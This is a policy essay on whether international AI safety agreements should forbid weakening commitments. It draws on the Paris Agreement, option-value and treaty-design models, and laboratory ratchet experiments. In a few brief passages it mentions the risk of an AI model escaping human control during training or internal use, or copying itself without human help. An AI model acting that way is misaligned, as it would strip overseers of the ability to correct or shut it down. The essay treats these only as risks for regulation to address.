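# No-backsliding rules for AI and the risk of locking in early mistakes

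## No-backsliding rules and the ways an early AI rule can be wrong

Under a no-backsliding rule, also called a one-way ratchet, a new commitment or standard may not be weaker than the one it replaces. Environmental law has used such rules for decades. In AI policy, the idea appears in plans for an international agreement under which each country would write its own safety commitments and then give up the right to weaken them.

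Safety rules take time and money, and a government that keeps them while its rivals don't may come to regret it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports that researchers want international agreements partly because competition could lead states to neglect safety. A no-backsliding rule is appealing because it closes off one way of giving in to that pressure. But it preserves bad pledges as well as good ones, and countries are writing their first AI rules while they still know rather little about which rules work.

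### Free content, binding procedure

Under such an agreement, each country makes a self-set commitment, meaning that it decides what to pledge, but it must follow a set procedure. In each review round, held at a fixed interval, every party has to report what it has done, let others examine the report, and submit a new commitment. The no-backsliding rule applies when the new commitment replaces the old one.

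The model for no-backsliding rules is the *Paris Agreement*, the 2015 treaty under the United Nations' framework convention on climate change. Under Article 4.3, each country's next self-set climate pledge, or "nationally determined contribution", "will represent a progression beyond" its current one. The new pledge should also "reflect its highest possible ambition", given the country's responsibilities, capabilities and circumstances. Read literally, the progression requirement is stricter than no-backsliding, because a pledge identical to the last one would not be a progression.

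Article 4 also requires each party to communicate a pledge every five years, taking account of a collective stocktake of progress, and the pledges are recorded in a public registry. Between rounds, a party may adjust its pledge to raise its ambition, but Article 4 has no matching paragraph for lowering it. The duties to prepare and communicate pledges use "shall", the usual treaty word for an obligation, while the progression sentence uses the softer "will". Article 4 doesn't oblige a country to meet its target, only to intend to meet it and to pursue domestic measures with that aim. The legal scholar Lavanya Rajamani, in *Ambition and Differentiation in the 2015 Paris Agreement*, describes the core of this arrangement as binding obligations of conduct, accompanied by a system of oversight.

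Letting countries choose the content of their own pledges has brought wide participation in the Paris Agreement, which has more than 190 parties. Under the earlier Kyoto Protocol, parties negotiated binding emission targets collectively, and that strictness probably kept out some large polluters, including the United States, according to Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*. The essay also describes the drawbacks of the Paris approach: some countries pledge too little, others pledge what they cannot deliver, and governments hesitate to criticise each other for fear of drawing attention to their own failures.

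Many countries have missed even the deadline for submitting new pledges under the Paris Agreement. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that pledges were due in February 2025, but only 57 of 194 parties had submitted one by that September. A no-backsliding rule has no effect if a country never submits its next pledge. It also can't stop a country from leaving, which the treaty permits on a year's notice and the United States has done twice.

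### AI agreements and proposals up to December 2026

In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, a 2026 essay in Pearls and Irritations, former Spanish foreign minister Ana Palacio argued for copying the Paris model. Her agreement would include common definitions of frontier models (the most capable ones), mandatory incident reports, shared evaluation standards and independent testing. Because rival powers distrust each other, she would add verification like that used in nuclear treaties. Technical and political bodies would regularly review each element and strengthen it over time. This comes close to a ratchet, because Palacio provides for strengthening the elements but does not discuss what should happen if one turns out to be a mistake.

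The paper *Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons from the Paris Agreement* (2026) proposes combining voluntary commitments, peer accountability and shared goals, on the grounds that imposing goals on countries does not widen participation and leaving them entirely free does not produce results. The Harvard essay is more doubtful, reporting that most experts who compare climate and AI governance would prefer a body that assesses the science, like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to a treaty.

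Limits that countries set together can become outdated, just as self-set commitments can. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a group of states that together cap the size of AI training runs. It acknowledges that advances in AI capabilities or development methods could undermine the scheme.

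No AI agreement in force appears to contain a no-backsliding rule. The candidate with the most legal weight is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI and human rights, which the Council of Europe (2026) calls the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. It had 21 signatories by 15 June 2026, and the European Union ratified it on 15 May, as the Council of Europe announced. It takes effect about three months after five parties, including three Council member states, have ratified it, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Even then it would not prevent backsliding in this sense, because it places the same general duties on all parties and does not have them set a series of their own pledges, each of which could be weaker than the last.

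The newest multi-country text is the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which is unrelated to the climate treaty. Leaders of nine countries, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, signed it on 9 November 2026, as did nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The United States and China did not sign. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with methods that keep up with the models' abilities, and shared information about incidents. Nothing in it stops a signatory from doing less next year. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text is too weak.

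The "Manchester Compact" is so far a name and a list of aims. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said Britain would seek agreement on it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails": human control over AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI serves good ends. None of them covers whether rules can be weakened later. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December.

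American opposition may stop the plan before anyone drafts a review clause. According to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026), a White House official said that Washington would press G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) notes that the plan needs both the United States and China. Britain is putting the international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law of its own, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has separately asked states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). So the design is still open, including whether it should have a no-backsliding rule.

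### Ineffective, too costly, or aimed at the wrong risk

In the early days of steam trains, officials worried that passengers would suffocate at speeds above 20 miles an hour and paid too little attention to exploding boilers. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser tell this story in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, a February 2026 essay in The Regulatory Review, and ask whether AI regulators are about to repeat the mistake. They worry that governments acting now may pass ineffective rules with the wrong goals. Being ineffective and having the wrong goal are separate mistakes, and a rule can also cost too much.

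A rule is ineffective when complying with it does not reduce the danger. One example would be a law that lets a developer release any model that passes a standard set of safety tests. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes in prompt wording can shift a model's score considerably. The tests also cannot cover every danger, because nobody can list in advance all the ways a model could cause harm. The British institute that runs such tests has stated that the tests cannot certify a system as safe, so a law that treats a pass as proof of safety would mostly produce false confidence.

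A rule can also work as intended and still do more harm than good. Finke discusses a cap on the computing power that developers may use to train a model. Suppose researchers later find dependable ways to make large models safe. The cap would then hold back useful systems for no gain in safety, and an agreement with no provision for relaxing it could stay in force after the reason for it had gone. Finke adds that someone with an interest in keeping a limit may spend resources defending it even after safe development becomes possible. But any company or government under competitive pressure will also say that a rule it dislikes does more harm than good, and the parties will dispute whether the risk has really gone.

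The AI counterpart of the suffocating passengers might be a rule that applies only when a developer releases a model to the public. Such a rule addresses what customers could do with the model. If the serious danger is that a model escapes human control inside the company, during training or while staff use it for research, the rule doesn't apply. The companies that signed the Paris Declaration evidently considered this danger, since their promise to maintain shutdown mechanisms extends to training and internal use.

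A ratchet affects these mistakes differently because it forbids removing protections but allows adding them. A country that aimed at the wrong risk can add a rule for the right one, and a country with useless tests can add useful ones. But both must keep applying the old rule, which may be tolerable once and less so after several rounds, especially if the same few experts have to run everything. If a rule is too burdensome, adding another doesn't help. The only remedy is retrogression, a deliberate step that lowers an existing level of protection. A ratchet can do the most damage by blocking this step, although the case for having a ratchet is also strongest here.

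Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser want governments to treat revision as normal and to practice regulatory learning, in which officials change rules in response to evidence about the rules' effects and the technology. They also observe that rules tend to persist anyway, because agreement is hard to reach and institutions prefer stability. That makes an extra legal lock look unnecessary, but their essay opens with the European Commission announcing plans to revise the EU's AI Act before it had fully taken effect, apparently under heavy American pressure. Perhaps rules persist only until somebody powerful wants them gone, in which case inertia is a poor substitute for a no-backsliding rule.

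### An invented country's pledge

A hypothetical country joins a commit-and-review agreement and pledges that developers will report every training run above 10^26 operations and put the resulting model through a fixed set of tests for whether it can help with biological weapons. Operations are the individual calculations a computer performs during training, and a legal trigger based on their number is called a compute threshold.

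The pledge is realistic. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on training runs above 10^26 operations, and a vetoed California bill would have started at the same threshold. The EU's AI Act has a threshold of 10^25. Lawmakers like to measure training compute because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and because inspectors can detect and count it, unlike most things about a model.

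By the next review round, the pledge has failed in two places. Developers are now training dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Scholefield and colleagues explain that better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Suppose, for illustration, that the requirement halves every year. Over a five-year round it falls by a factor of 32, so a model that once took 10^26 operations takes about 3 × 10^24. That is below the threshold, so the country's inspectors never hear of the model. Drafters of real rules have expected thresholds to become outdated, and some have given an agency the job of updating the figure. Under one treaty proposal in the review, states would meet at least once a year to reconsider the threshold, and two other researchers suggest revising it as often as every couple of months.

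The tests also no longer distinguish safe models from unsafe ones, because every new model now answers nearly all the questions correctly. Scholefield and colleagues report an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model that cannot answer questions about biology is probably safe in that respect, but one that can is not necessarily able to help a novice build a weapon. Only low scores were informative, so now that no new model gets one, officials learn nothing from the tests, though developers still have to run them.

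### Measure or level of protection

The country now wants to repair its pledge. It would lower the compute threshold, or perhaps replace it with a trigger based on what a model can do. It would also drop the old tests and bring in something closer to what Righetti suggests, a controlled trial of whether non-experts get dangerously far with a model's help. Whether the agreement allows these changes depends on whether it forbids weakening the measure itself, meaning the 10^26 threshold and the particular tests, or the level of protection that the measure is meant to secure.

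If the rule protects the measure, the country may lower the threshold, since that brings more training runs under the pledge, and it may add the trial, but it cannot drop the old tests. Switching to the capability trigger would probably break the rule too. The pledge would no longer cover a very large training run that yields a harmless weather model, so on paper it would have shrunk, even if the new trigger catches every dangerous small model that the old one missed. Yet the country could comply fully by resubmitting its old pledge word for word, although that pledge now protects people much less than it did five years earlier.

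If the rule preserves the level of protection, these results reverse. The repairs are lawful if the new arrangement secures at least as much safety as the old, and resubmitting the old pledge could itself count as backsliding. This rule is better in substance, but it requires somebody to measure protection. Under the Paris Agreement, developed countries should set absolute emission targets for their whole economies, which lets reviewers compare two such pledges by subtraction. AI safety has no common unit, like the tonne of carbon dioxide, that would allow the same comparison.

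Finke finds the same difficulty with compute caps. A cap has to change over time because compute is only a proxy for danger. Limits on dangerous abilities, such as a model copying itself without human help or carrying out serious cyberattacks, might never need relaxing, because they would track the risk directly. But nobody yet has a definition of these abilities that holds up against developers trying to get around it. So for now, Finke finds it more promising to combine limits that inspectors can verify with agreed conditions for relaxing them.

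A less honest country than the invented one could exploit the same weakness by swapping a demanding test for an easy one, calling the two equivalent, and leaving the reviewers to prove otherwise. Anyone can check whether the figure of 10^26 is still in a pledge, but it takes expertise, access to the models, and some agreement on what counts as protection to judge whether a trial with volunteers protects the public as well as a list of biology questions once did. Human-rights lawyers have tests for deciding when a weaker rule is justified, but a country can invoke them only if the agreement has an escape clause, which lets a party depart from the no-backsliding rule under stated conditions. If there is no such clause and reviewers look only at the measure, the invented country's safest course is to keep running tests that everyone involved knows are worthless.

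## Models of when a rule should be hard to undo

When the invented country joined its agreement, it gave up the chance to drop a test after learning that the test was useless. It also gained if its next government would otherwise have dropped a useful test to please an industry. Economists and political scientists have modelled both situations, usually in the context of forests, factories or tariffs. Much of their reasoning applies to AI rules, though some of their assumptions don't.

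### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate article the same year, asked how a planner should treat an irreversible decision. Fisher (1997) gave a simple version of the problem in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. A planner can develop a tract of wild land now, or wait one period and decide then. Development is permanent. Nobody yet knows how much people will value the land in its wild state, but this will be known by the second period.

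In an invented example, developed land will be worth 10 in the second period, and wild land will be worth either 4 or 14, with equal probability. Wild land is worth 9 on average, so a planner who compares averages will choose to develop. A planner who waits to learn the value of wild land can develop if it is 4 and preserve the land if it is 14. The land is then worth 10 or 14, an average of 12. This is 2 more than developed land is worth, so developing at once makes sense only if it brings in more than 2 extra in the first period.

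Fisher's general formula for the difference is E[max(D, W)] − max(E[D], E[W]), where D and W are the second-period values of developed and wild land, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. The difference is never negative, because choosing after the news arrives can't be worse on average than choosing before. Economists call it option value, or quasi-option value. According to the OECD, it arises only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

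Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty* applies similar reasoning to companies. In another invented example, a firm can spend an unrecoverable 1,000 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for 100 this year. From next year they will sell for either 150 or 50, permanently and with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10 percent. Building today yields an expected profit of 100, which passes the usual test. But waiting a year and building only if the price rises is better, because the firm then makes 650 half the time, for an expected profit of about 295 in today's money. Fisher proved that the land problem and the factory problem have the same mathematical form.

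Under a strict ratchet, adopting a safety rule is like building the factory. Option value is mainly a reason to avoid locking rules in, not a reason to delay making them, because a later government can repeal an ordinary rule and officials often learn more about a rule by running it than by debating it. The argument is also clearest for yes-or-no decisions. When a government is choosing how strict a rule should be, uncertainty doesn't always favour starting with a lenient one.

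### A later government's temptation

Now suppose the rule works. Its costs fall this year on companies that know exactly what they are paying, while its benefit is an accident that doesn't happen, perhaps in another country. A government may foresee that its successors will give in to those companies, or that it will give in itself the next time a rival country pulls ahead, so it may want to make the rule hard to undo beforehand. This is the commitment problem, in which whoever has to carry out the plan that was best in advance will want to abandon it, even though nobody has learned anything new about whether it works.

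Doubt about a rule's future can weaken it even while it is in force. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, points out that firms can't recover most of what they invest and can usually delay, which makes them very sensitive to risk. A government that wants them to invest should therefore try to keep its policies stable and credible. An AI developer deciding whether to build a secure data centre or hire permanent testing staff is in much the same position. If its managers expect the requirement to disappear after the next election, they will use temporary measures instead of making these investments.

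### A two-period example

A small calculation puts the two dangers side by side. All its numbers are assumptions, chosen for easy arithmetic.

A country adopts a safety rule that could last two periods. With probability p the rule is right and brings a benefit B in each period it is in force. Otherwise it is wrong and does harm C in each such period. After the first period everyone learns which it is. Let p = 0.7, B = 10 and C = 6. The expected value of the first period is then 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 6 = 5.2, whether or not the country keeps the rule for the second.

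If later governments can repeal the rule freely, they drop it when it is wrong, as they should. But when it is right they still drop it, for bad reasons, with probability q. Under a strict ratchet the rule stays in either case. The ratchet does better than free repeal when

pqB > (1 − p)C.

The left side is the average loss from dropping a good rule, and the right side is the average loss from keeping a bad one. With the assumed numbers, the condition is 7q > 1.8, so q must be above about 0.26. A country that expects its successors to drop a good rule more than about a quarter of the time should choose the ratchet, even though doing so carries a 30 percent chance of locking in a mistake.

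The country could also keep the ratchet but let a government ask a review body for permission to relax the rule. Suppose governments apply whenever the rule is wrong and also whenever they want to escape a good rule for bad reasons. The body grants a share s of the warranted requests and a share f of the unwarranted ones. The table uses q = 0.5, s = 0.8 and f = 0.2.

| Arrangement | Formula for the second period | Second period | Both periods |
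|---|---|---|---|
| Free repeal | p(1 − q)B | 3.5 | 8.7 |
| Strict ratchet | pB − (1 − p)C | 5.2 | 10.4 |
| Ratchet with review | p(1 − qf)B − (1 − p)(1 − s)C | 5.94 | 11.14 |

Governments that always kept good rules and dropped bad ones would reach 12.2, so the review gets fairly close. But it improves on the strict ratchet only if s/f is greater than pqB / ((1 − p)C), which is about 1.94 here, so the body must be nearly twice as likely to approve a warranted request as an unwarranted one. A body that decided by coin toss would bring the total down to 9.55, and the country would be better off with no review. Meeting this standard is harder than it sounds, because reviewers of AI rules have no agreed unit for measuring protection and the applicants will employ good lawyers.

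A strict ratchet also deters governments from trying uncertain rules. Suppose later governments are entirely faithful, so that q = 0. With free repeal, a trial is worth 2pB − (1 − p)C, because the country suffers the loss from a mistake only once. That is positive when p is above C / (2B + C), or about 0.23. Under the ratchet the country suffers the loss twice, so p must be above C / (B + C), which is 0.375. A rule with a 30 percent chance of being right is therefore worth 1.8 with free repeal but −2.4 under the ratchet, so a sensible government doesn't adopt it and nobody finds out whether it would have worked.

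Successors' temptation to drop good rules narrows this gap but never reverses it. At q = 0.5, a trial with free repeal is worthwhile once p reaches about 0.29. Even if successors are certain to drop every good rule, that threshold rises only to 0.375, the same as under the ratchet. So in this example the ratchet can preserve a rule that was already worth adopting, but it can't make a doubtful rule worth adopting. Adding the review in the table lowers the ratchet's threshold to about 0.27, slightly below the threshold for free repeal at the same q.

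### Lasting harm and other omissions

The example leaves out permanent harm, which could come from either kind of mistake. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, models policies that prevent irreversible environmental damage but have unrecoverable costs. The costs are a reason to wait, and the risk of permanent damage is a reason to act early. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, counts political inflexibility and sunk costs among the reasons to wait, and reports that in environmental policy these reasons are often stronger than the reasons to act early.

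That ranking may not hold for AI. If a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers that make it work), people can keep copies that no government can recall. An AI system that escaped human control might be harder still to recall. A bad rule can also do permanent damage, for instance if patients die because it delayed a useful medical system. But much of a bad rule's permanence comes from the ratchet itself, and drafters can choose a weaker one.

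Adding permanent harm to the example changes the answer. If dropping a good rule causes lasting damage of 30 on top of the lost benefit, the ratchet is the better choice whenever q is above about 0.06. If instead keeping a bad rule into the second period causes lasting damage of 12 on top of its ordinary harm, the ratchet is better only when q is above about 0.77. Nobody knows the real figures for AI, and people who disagree about ratchets may be assuming different ones.

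The assumption that everyone learns the truth after one period is also optimistic. If a rule is meant to prevent a rare catastrophe, five years without one might mean that the rule works, that it does nothing and the country was lucky, or that the danger was never there. There may also be no single truth to learn, because a rule that is right today can become wrong later, as the invented country's compute threshold of 10^26 did.

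Adding periods tends to favour the ratchet, because the temptation to repeal a good rule returns in every period. If the example had a third period, and a repealed rule never came back, the ratchet would do better when q was above about 0.18. But this assumes that a wrong rule does the same harm in each period, whereas an outdated AI rule could do more harm as the technology spreads.

The example also involves only one country, which can't leave the treaty and makes its pledge in good faith. Real governments can withdraw. They can also protect themselves against a ratchet by pledging less than they expect to do, which researchers have observed in laboratory experiments.

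### Agreements that end and start again

Treaty drafters can also keep a choice open by giving the agreement an end date. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) models when states should do this. Two states sign an agreement and know its total gain, g, but not how that gain will divide between them. State 1 expects a share m but gets m + e, and state 2 gets the rest. The shift e takes effect when they sign and never changes. Neither state can observe e directly. Each sees only an overall result, such as its national income, which also contains noise from causes unrelated to the agreement.

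The states can sign one agreement for two periods, or sign for one period and then renegotiate. If they renegotiate, they use what they have learned about e to restore the split they originally expected. Koremenos assumes that states dislike risk, that renegotiating or breaking an agreement reduces a state's payoff, and that it is impractical to write a contract covering every eventuality.

In this model, states gain more from a short first agreement when they are more uncertain about e, because renegotiation protects them from an unlucky split. They gain less from it the noisier their results are, because after one period they still can't tell what the agreement did. In a simulation where e could be −2, 0 or 2, Koremenos raised the probability of each non-zero value from 0.3 to 0.5, and the states switched from preferring the long agreement to preferring the renegotiated one. Adding noise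 without changing the uncertainty about e moved them toward the long agreement. Over a longer horizon, more noise means the states should wait longer before renegotiating. A later study, *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, confirmed on a random sample of treaties that greater uncertainty goes with limited duration.

Koremenos's main case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which states signed in 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to last forever. Many countries without nuclear weapons did not, because they couldn't yet tell what the treaty would do to their security or their civilian nuclear industries. The Italian delegate, Roberto Caracciolo, told the negotiators that "it is not the lot of man, to pledge eternity". Supporters of a permanent treaty replied that a known end date would push states to acquire weapons by that date. The negotiators settled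 on a term of 25 years, with reviews every five years and a conference at the end to decide whether to extend the treaty.

By 1995 many of the early worries had faded. Trade in civilian nuclear technology was flourishing under inspection, and nearly every country had joined. The 163 parties extended the treaty indefinitely. This fits the model well, although Koremenos concedes that a single case can't test a claim about how treaties differ. The parties still disagree under the permanent treaty. The German research institute SWP reports in *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* that the 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without consensus, but it still considers the treaty resilient.

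The noise result is hard to apply to AI, because the effects of a safety rule are hard to detect, which favors long terms, but the technology changes quickly, which favors short ones. Koremenos's model can't resolve this conflict, because its hidden quantity never changes after the states sign. For repeated shocks, Koremenos suggests a series of short agreements. If there are many parties and renegotiation would cost too much, states might instead set up an institution with the power to adjust the terms, as they did with the International Monetary Fund. The model is also about how states share a gain they are sure of, but an AI rule might produce no gain. Koremenos notes that the parties would then let the agreement lapse.

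An end date also helps a government that wants to escape a good rule, because it only has to refuse to renew. In Koremenos's model, if renegotiation fails, the parties return to where they were before signing. A sunset-and-replace clause is meant to remove that advantage by keeping the old rule in force until a successor is ready.

### Why leaving a rule should cost something

In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) argue that renegotiating a whole agreement is probably the most burdensome way to make it flexible. They study escape clauses instead. In their model, two countries have agreed to keep tariffs low. Each would gain by raising its own tariffs while the other kept its low, but both lose if both raise them. In every period, domestic firms press for protection, and nobody can predict how hard they will press. Without an escape clause,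 one period of intense pressure can destroy the agreement, because a government that gives in violates it and its partner retaliates.

An escape clause lets a government raise tariffs for one period, pay a penalty k and then return to the agreement. The government complies when pressure to raise tariffs is weak, because the penalty is greater than what it would gain by escaping, and it pays to escape when pressure is stronger. At a higher penalty, K, a government is indifferent between paying to stay in the agreement and leaving for good. If the drafters set k above K, a bad enough shock will eventually make a government leave, and the agreement will collapse. If they set k too low, governments use the clause constantly and the agreement achieves little. Rosendorff and Milner show that two identical countries would choose a moderate penalty, and that an agreement with such a clause is at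 least as good for both countries as one without it.

A government pays the penalty without a court to enforce it because it wants its partners to keep cooperating. The institution only has to confirm to the others that the government has paid. The clause should also make countries more willing to sign, since they know they won't be trapped if they have a bad year. This could partly offset a ratchet's tendency to deter them from signing.

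Trade law offers some evidence that countries use an escape clause less when using it carries a penalty. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main postwar trade treaty, entitled exporters to compensation or retaliation when a country used the official escape clause. Countries used it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used the antidumping clause, which carried no such obligation, more than 2,000 times from 1970 on. Other researchers attribute the difference to firms' lower chance of winning escape-clause cases. Rosendorff and Milner reply that governments reject those cases because granting them would lead to compensation or retaliation. In the 1990s, negotiators removed the right to retaliate during the first three years of each use of the official clause, partly to draw countries away from the alternatives.

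Whether a government accepts a penalty for leaving a rule depends on how badly it wants to leave, which may have nothing to do with whether the rule works. Suppose the penalty for relaxing the rule in the two-period example is 4. A government stuck with a wrong rule saves 6 by leaving, so it accepts the penalty. A government that would gain 3 in political support by dropping a good rule keeps it, but one that would gain 9 drops it. The penalty therefore stops governments that are weakly tempted to drop a good rule, but not those with a strong motive, such as fear of losing a race for military advantage. Stopping those would take a review of the government's reasons as well as a penalty.

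The model also relies on the damage being temporary. Trading partners tolerate a year of tariffs because they can recover from it and may want the same favour later. Rosendorff and Milner observe that arms-control treaties generally lack clauses for temporary escape, and suggest that domestic pressure is more predictable there than in trade. AI agreements would combine features of both. Companies would lobby as hard as they do over tariffs, but a one-year suspension of a safety rule might be long enough to cause irreversible harm. Countries would also disagree about the penalty for suspending a rule. In Rosendorff and Milner's account, a government that special interests can easily capture would want a low penalty, and one that can resist them would want a high one.

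### A limit that moves with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), two economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, propose a policy that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later. They model a firm that scales up a technology and a regulator that acts for society. The technology is either good or dangerous, and at first nobody knows which. The further the firm scales it up, the more society gains if it is good or loses if it is dangerous. The firm can stop scaling up but can never scale back down.

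People learn about the technology by doing, because a larger system reveals things that a smaller one didn't, and by waiting, because some side effects take time to appear. The firm always knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks, because it keeps an outsized share of the gains or doesn't bear all of the harm. The regulator can tax the firm, pay it, or forbid it to go beyond a certain level.

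Koh and Sanguanmoo define an adaptive speed limit as a cap for each period that depends on what the regulator has learned so far. The firm can choose any level up to the cap without paying anything, but it may not exceed the cap. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself.

Their first theorem is that this policy gives society the best possible worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm privately knows and however keen on risk it is. In the worst case, the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, so no policy can do better than the regulator's own choice. If the firm does know more, it may decide to stay below the cap, which also helps society because any fact that worries a risk-loving firm should also worry a more cautious regulator.

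The second theorem concerns commitment and assumes that the technology has finitely many possible levels. A policy is time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, the regulator could not switch to another that does at least as well against every possible firm and better against some. The adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy with the best worst-case guarantee. Other policies can match the guarantee by adding payments below the cap, but the regulator would later want to change them. Both results still hold if waiting also gives time to make a dangerous technology safe, provided that making it safe is no easier at larger scales.

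In the model, a good AI policy needs no lock because nobody would want to undo it, but the model's regulator has the same aims in every period. A real government that drops a good rule under pressure does so because it has started to care more about an industry's profits or a rival's progress, and the theorem doesn't cover that change. The model also has only one regulator and one firm, with no competing countries. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide them and how anyone would enforce them. They also think, with hindsight, that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, since further scaling has taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

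Their speed limit also moves in the opposite direction from a ratchet. It never comes down, because the firm can't reverse the technology. It stays where it is when the news is bad and rises when the regulator has learned enough to allow more. A no-backsliding rule that protected the limit itself would forbid every increase.

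## Laboratory experiments with pledges that may not fall

A country that knows its first pledge will become the minimum for all its later ones has a reason to pledge little. Economists knew about this "ratchet effect" long before the Paris Agreement. Gallier and Sturm (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas*, trace the idea to a 1957 book on Soviet factory managers, who had reason not to beat this year's target if a higher one would follow. They also cite a study which found that Japanese television makers held back on efficiency under a rule that televisions sold in a future target year had to be at least as energy-efficient as the most efficient one sold in a base year.

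In those cases somebody else set the target, but some treaties let countries choose their own contributions to something that benefits everyone. Economists study that situation with the public goods game.

### Why one generous round can be expensive

*More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not* (Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm, 2024) uses a simple version of the game. Four players get 100 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot gives every player half a token, so the group gets back two tokens but the contributor gets back only half a token. Each player ends the round with 200 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and with 100 if nobody contributes. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the three have 150 each and the free rider has 250.

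Suppose the game lasts five rounds. One player trusts the others and gives 60 tokens in the first round, while the other three give 10 each and never change. She earns 85 in that round. If she can then cut her contribution to 10, she earns 110 in each later round and 525 in all, which is 25 less than if she had given 10 from the start. Under a no-backsliding rule she has to keep giving at least 60, so she earns no more than 425 in all and loses at least 125 by having trusted the others.

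### Low first contributions

Gallier and Sturm tested whether people anticipate this. In 2019 they divided 340 participants at a laboratory in Magdeburg, Germany, into 85 groups of four. The payoffs were a little more complicated than in the example. In each round, a selfish player did best by giving 15 of 100 tokens, and the group did best if everyone gave 90. The results are therefore easiest to read as cooperation rates, where 0 percent means giving 15 tokens and 100 percent means giving 90.

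Some groups could change their contributions freely. In a second set of groups, no player could give less than in the previous round. In a third, each player had to give more than in the previous round, a rule close to the literal wording of the Paris Agreement. Each group played five games of five rounds, and the minimum contribution reset to zero at the start of each game.

Standard theory predicts that the rule will make no difference to the total. A selfish player who intends to give 15 every time is unaffected by a ban on giving less, and one who must keep giving more can start at 13 and finish at 17. But in the experiment, players in the free groups began at a cooperation rate of 49 percent, while those under the two ratchets began at 11 and 10 percent. Contributions then fell in the free groups and rose under the ratchets, but over all rounds the ratchets still roughly halved cooperation.

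The players were cautious even in their first game, after only two practice rounds. Opening cooperation was 57 percent in the free groups and about 22 percent under the ratchets. It fell further with experience, and by the fifth game players who had to raise their contributions every round opened at less than 2 percent.

Gallier and Sturm think the main reason is fear of exploitation. Under the ratchets, participants who had given more than the rest of their group in one game cooperated less in the next than other participants, by 7 points under the weaker rule and 9 under the stricter one. In the free groups the difference was less than 1 point. The reaction was strongest in the early games and had faded by the last two.

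### The same total, but later

The 2024 experiment makes the ratchet look less harmful. It had 368 participants, recruited in Cologne, and each group played only one game of five rounds. Players in half the groups made one decision per round, while the rest made five smaller ones, each adding to what they had already given that round. The selfish choice was to give nothing, and the group did best when everyone gave everything, so the number of tokens given is also the cooperation rate.

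| Experiment | Rule for contributions | First round (%) | Last round (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallier and Sturm | Free | 49.4 | 28.7 | 39.8 |
| | May not fall | 11.3 | 32.3 | 22.3 |
| | Must rise | 10.1 | 30.3 | 20.3 |
| Gallier and colleagues, one decision per round | Free | 46.4 | 11.1 | 31.5 |
| | May not fall | 20.9 | 35.6 | 28.7 |
| Gallier and colleagues, five decisions per round | Free | 67.8 | 52.1 | 59.5 |
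| | May not fall | 47.1 | 68.1 | 58.4 |

First contributions were again much lower under the ratchet, but average contributions with and without it were statistically indistinguishable. Gallier and colleagues had simulated groups in which half the players were selfish and half matched what others gave. In those simulations, a ratchet left average contributions unchanged if it cut the matching players' first contributions to a little under half of what they would have given without it. In the laboratory, the ratchet cut first contributions to 45 percent of their level without it.

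The two experiments' results for the average may differ because players in the earlier one grew more suspicious over five games. A government joins an agreement once, so a single game is probably the better comparison. But the ratchet did not raise the average in either experiment, and in both it moved effort from early rounds to late ones. With five-year review rounds, a country makes its fifth pledge twenty years after its first, a long time to wait for a serious AI safety rule.

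Splitting each round into five decisions nearly doubled contributions, with or without the ratchet. A player could give a little, see whether the others did the same, and then give more. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling proposed building trust this way. Taking small steps also explains why some older experiments found that ratchets helped. In *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game* (Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues, 2001), players could revise their contributions continuously during each period. According to Gallier and Sturm, cooperation improved when players could only raise their contributions, particularly if they saw only the lowest one in the group. Nothing carried over from one period to the next, so a player risked only a small step at a time.

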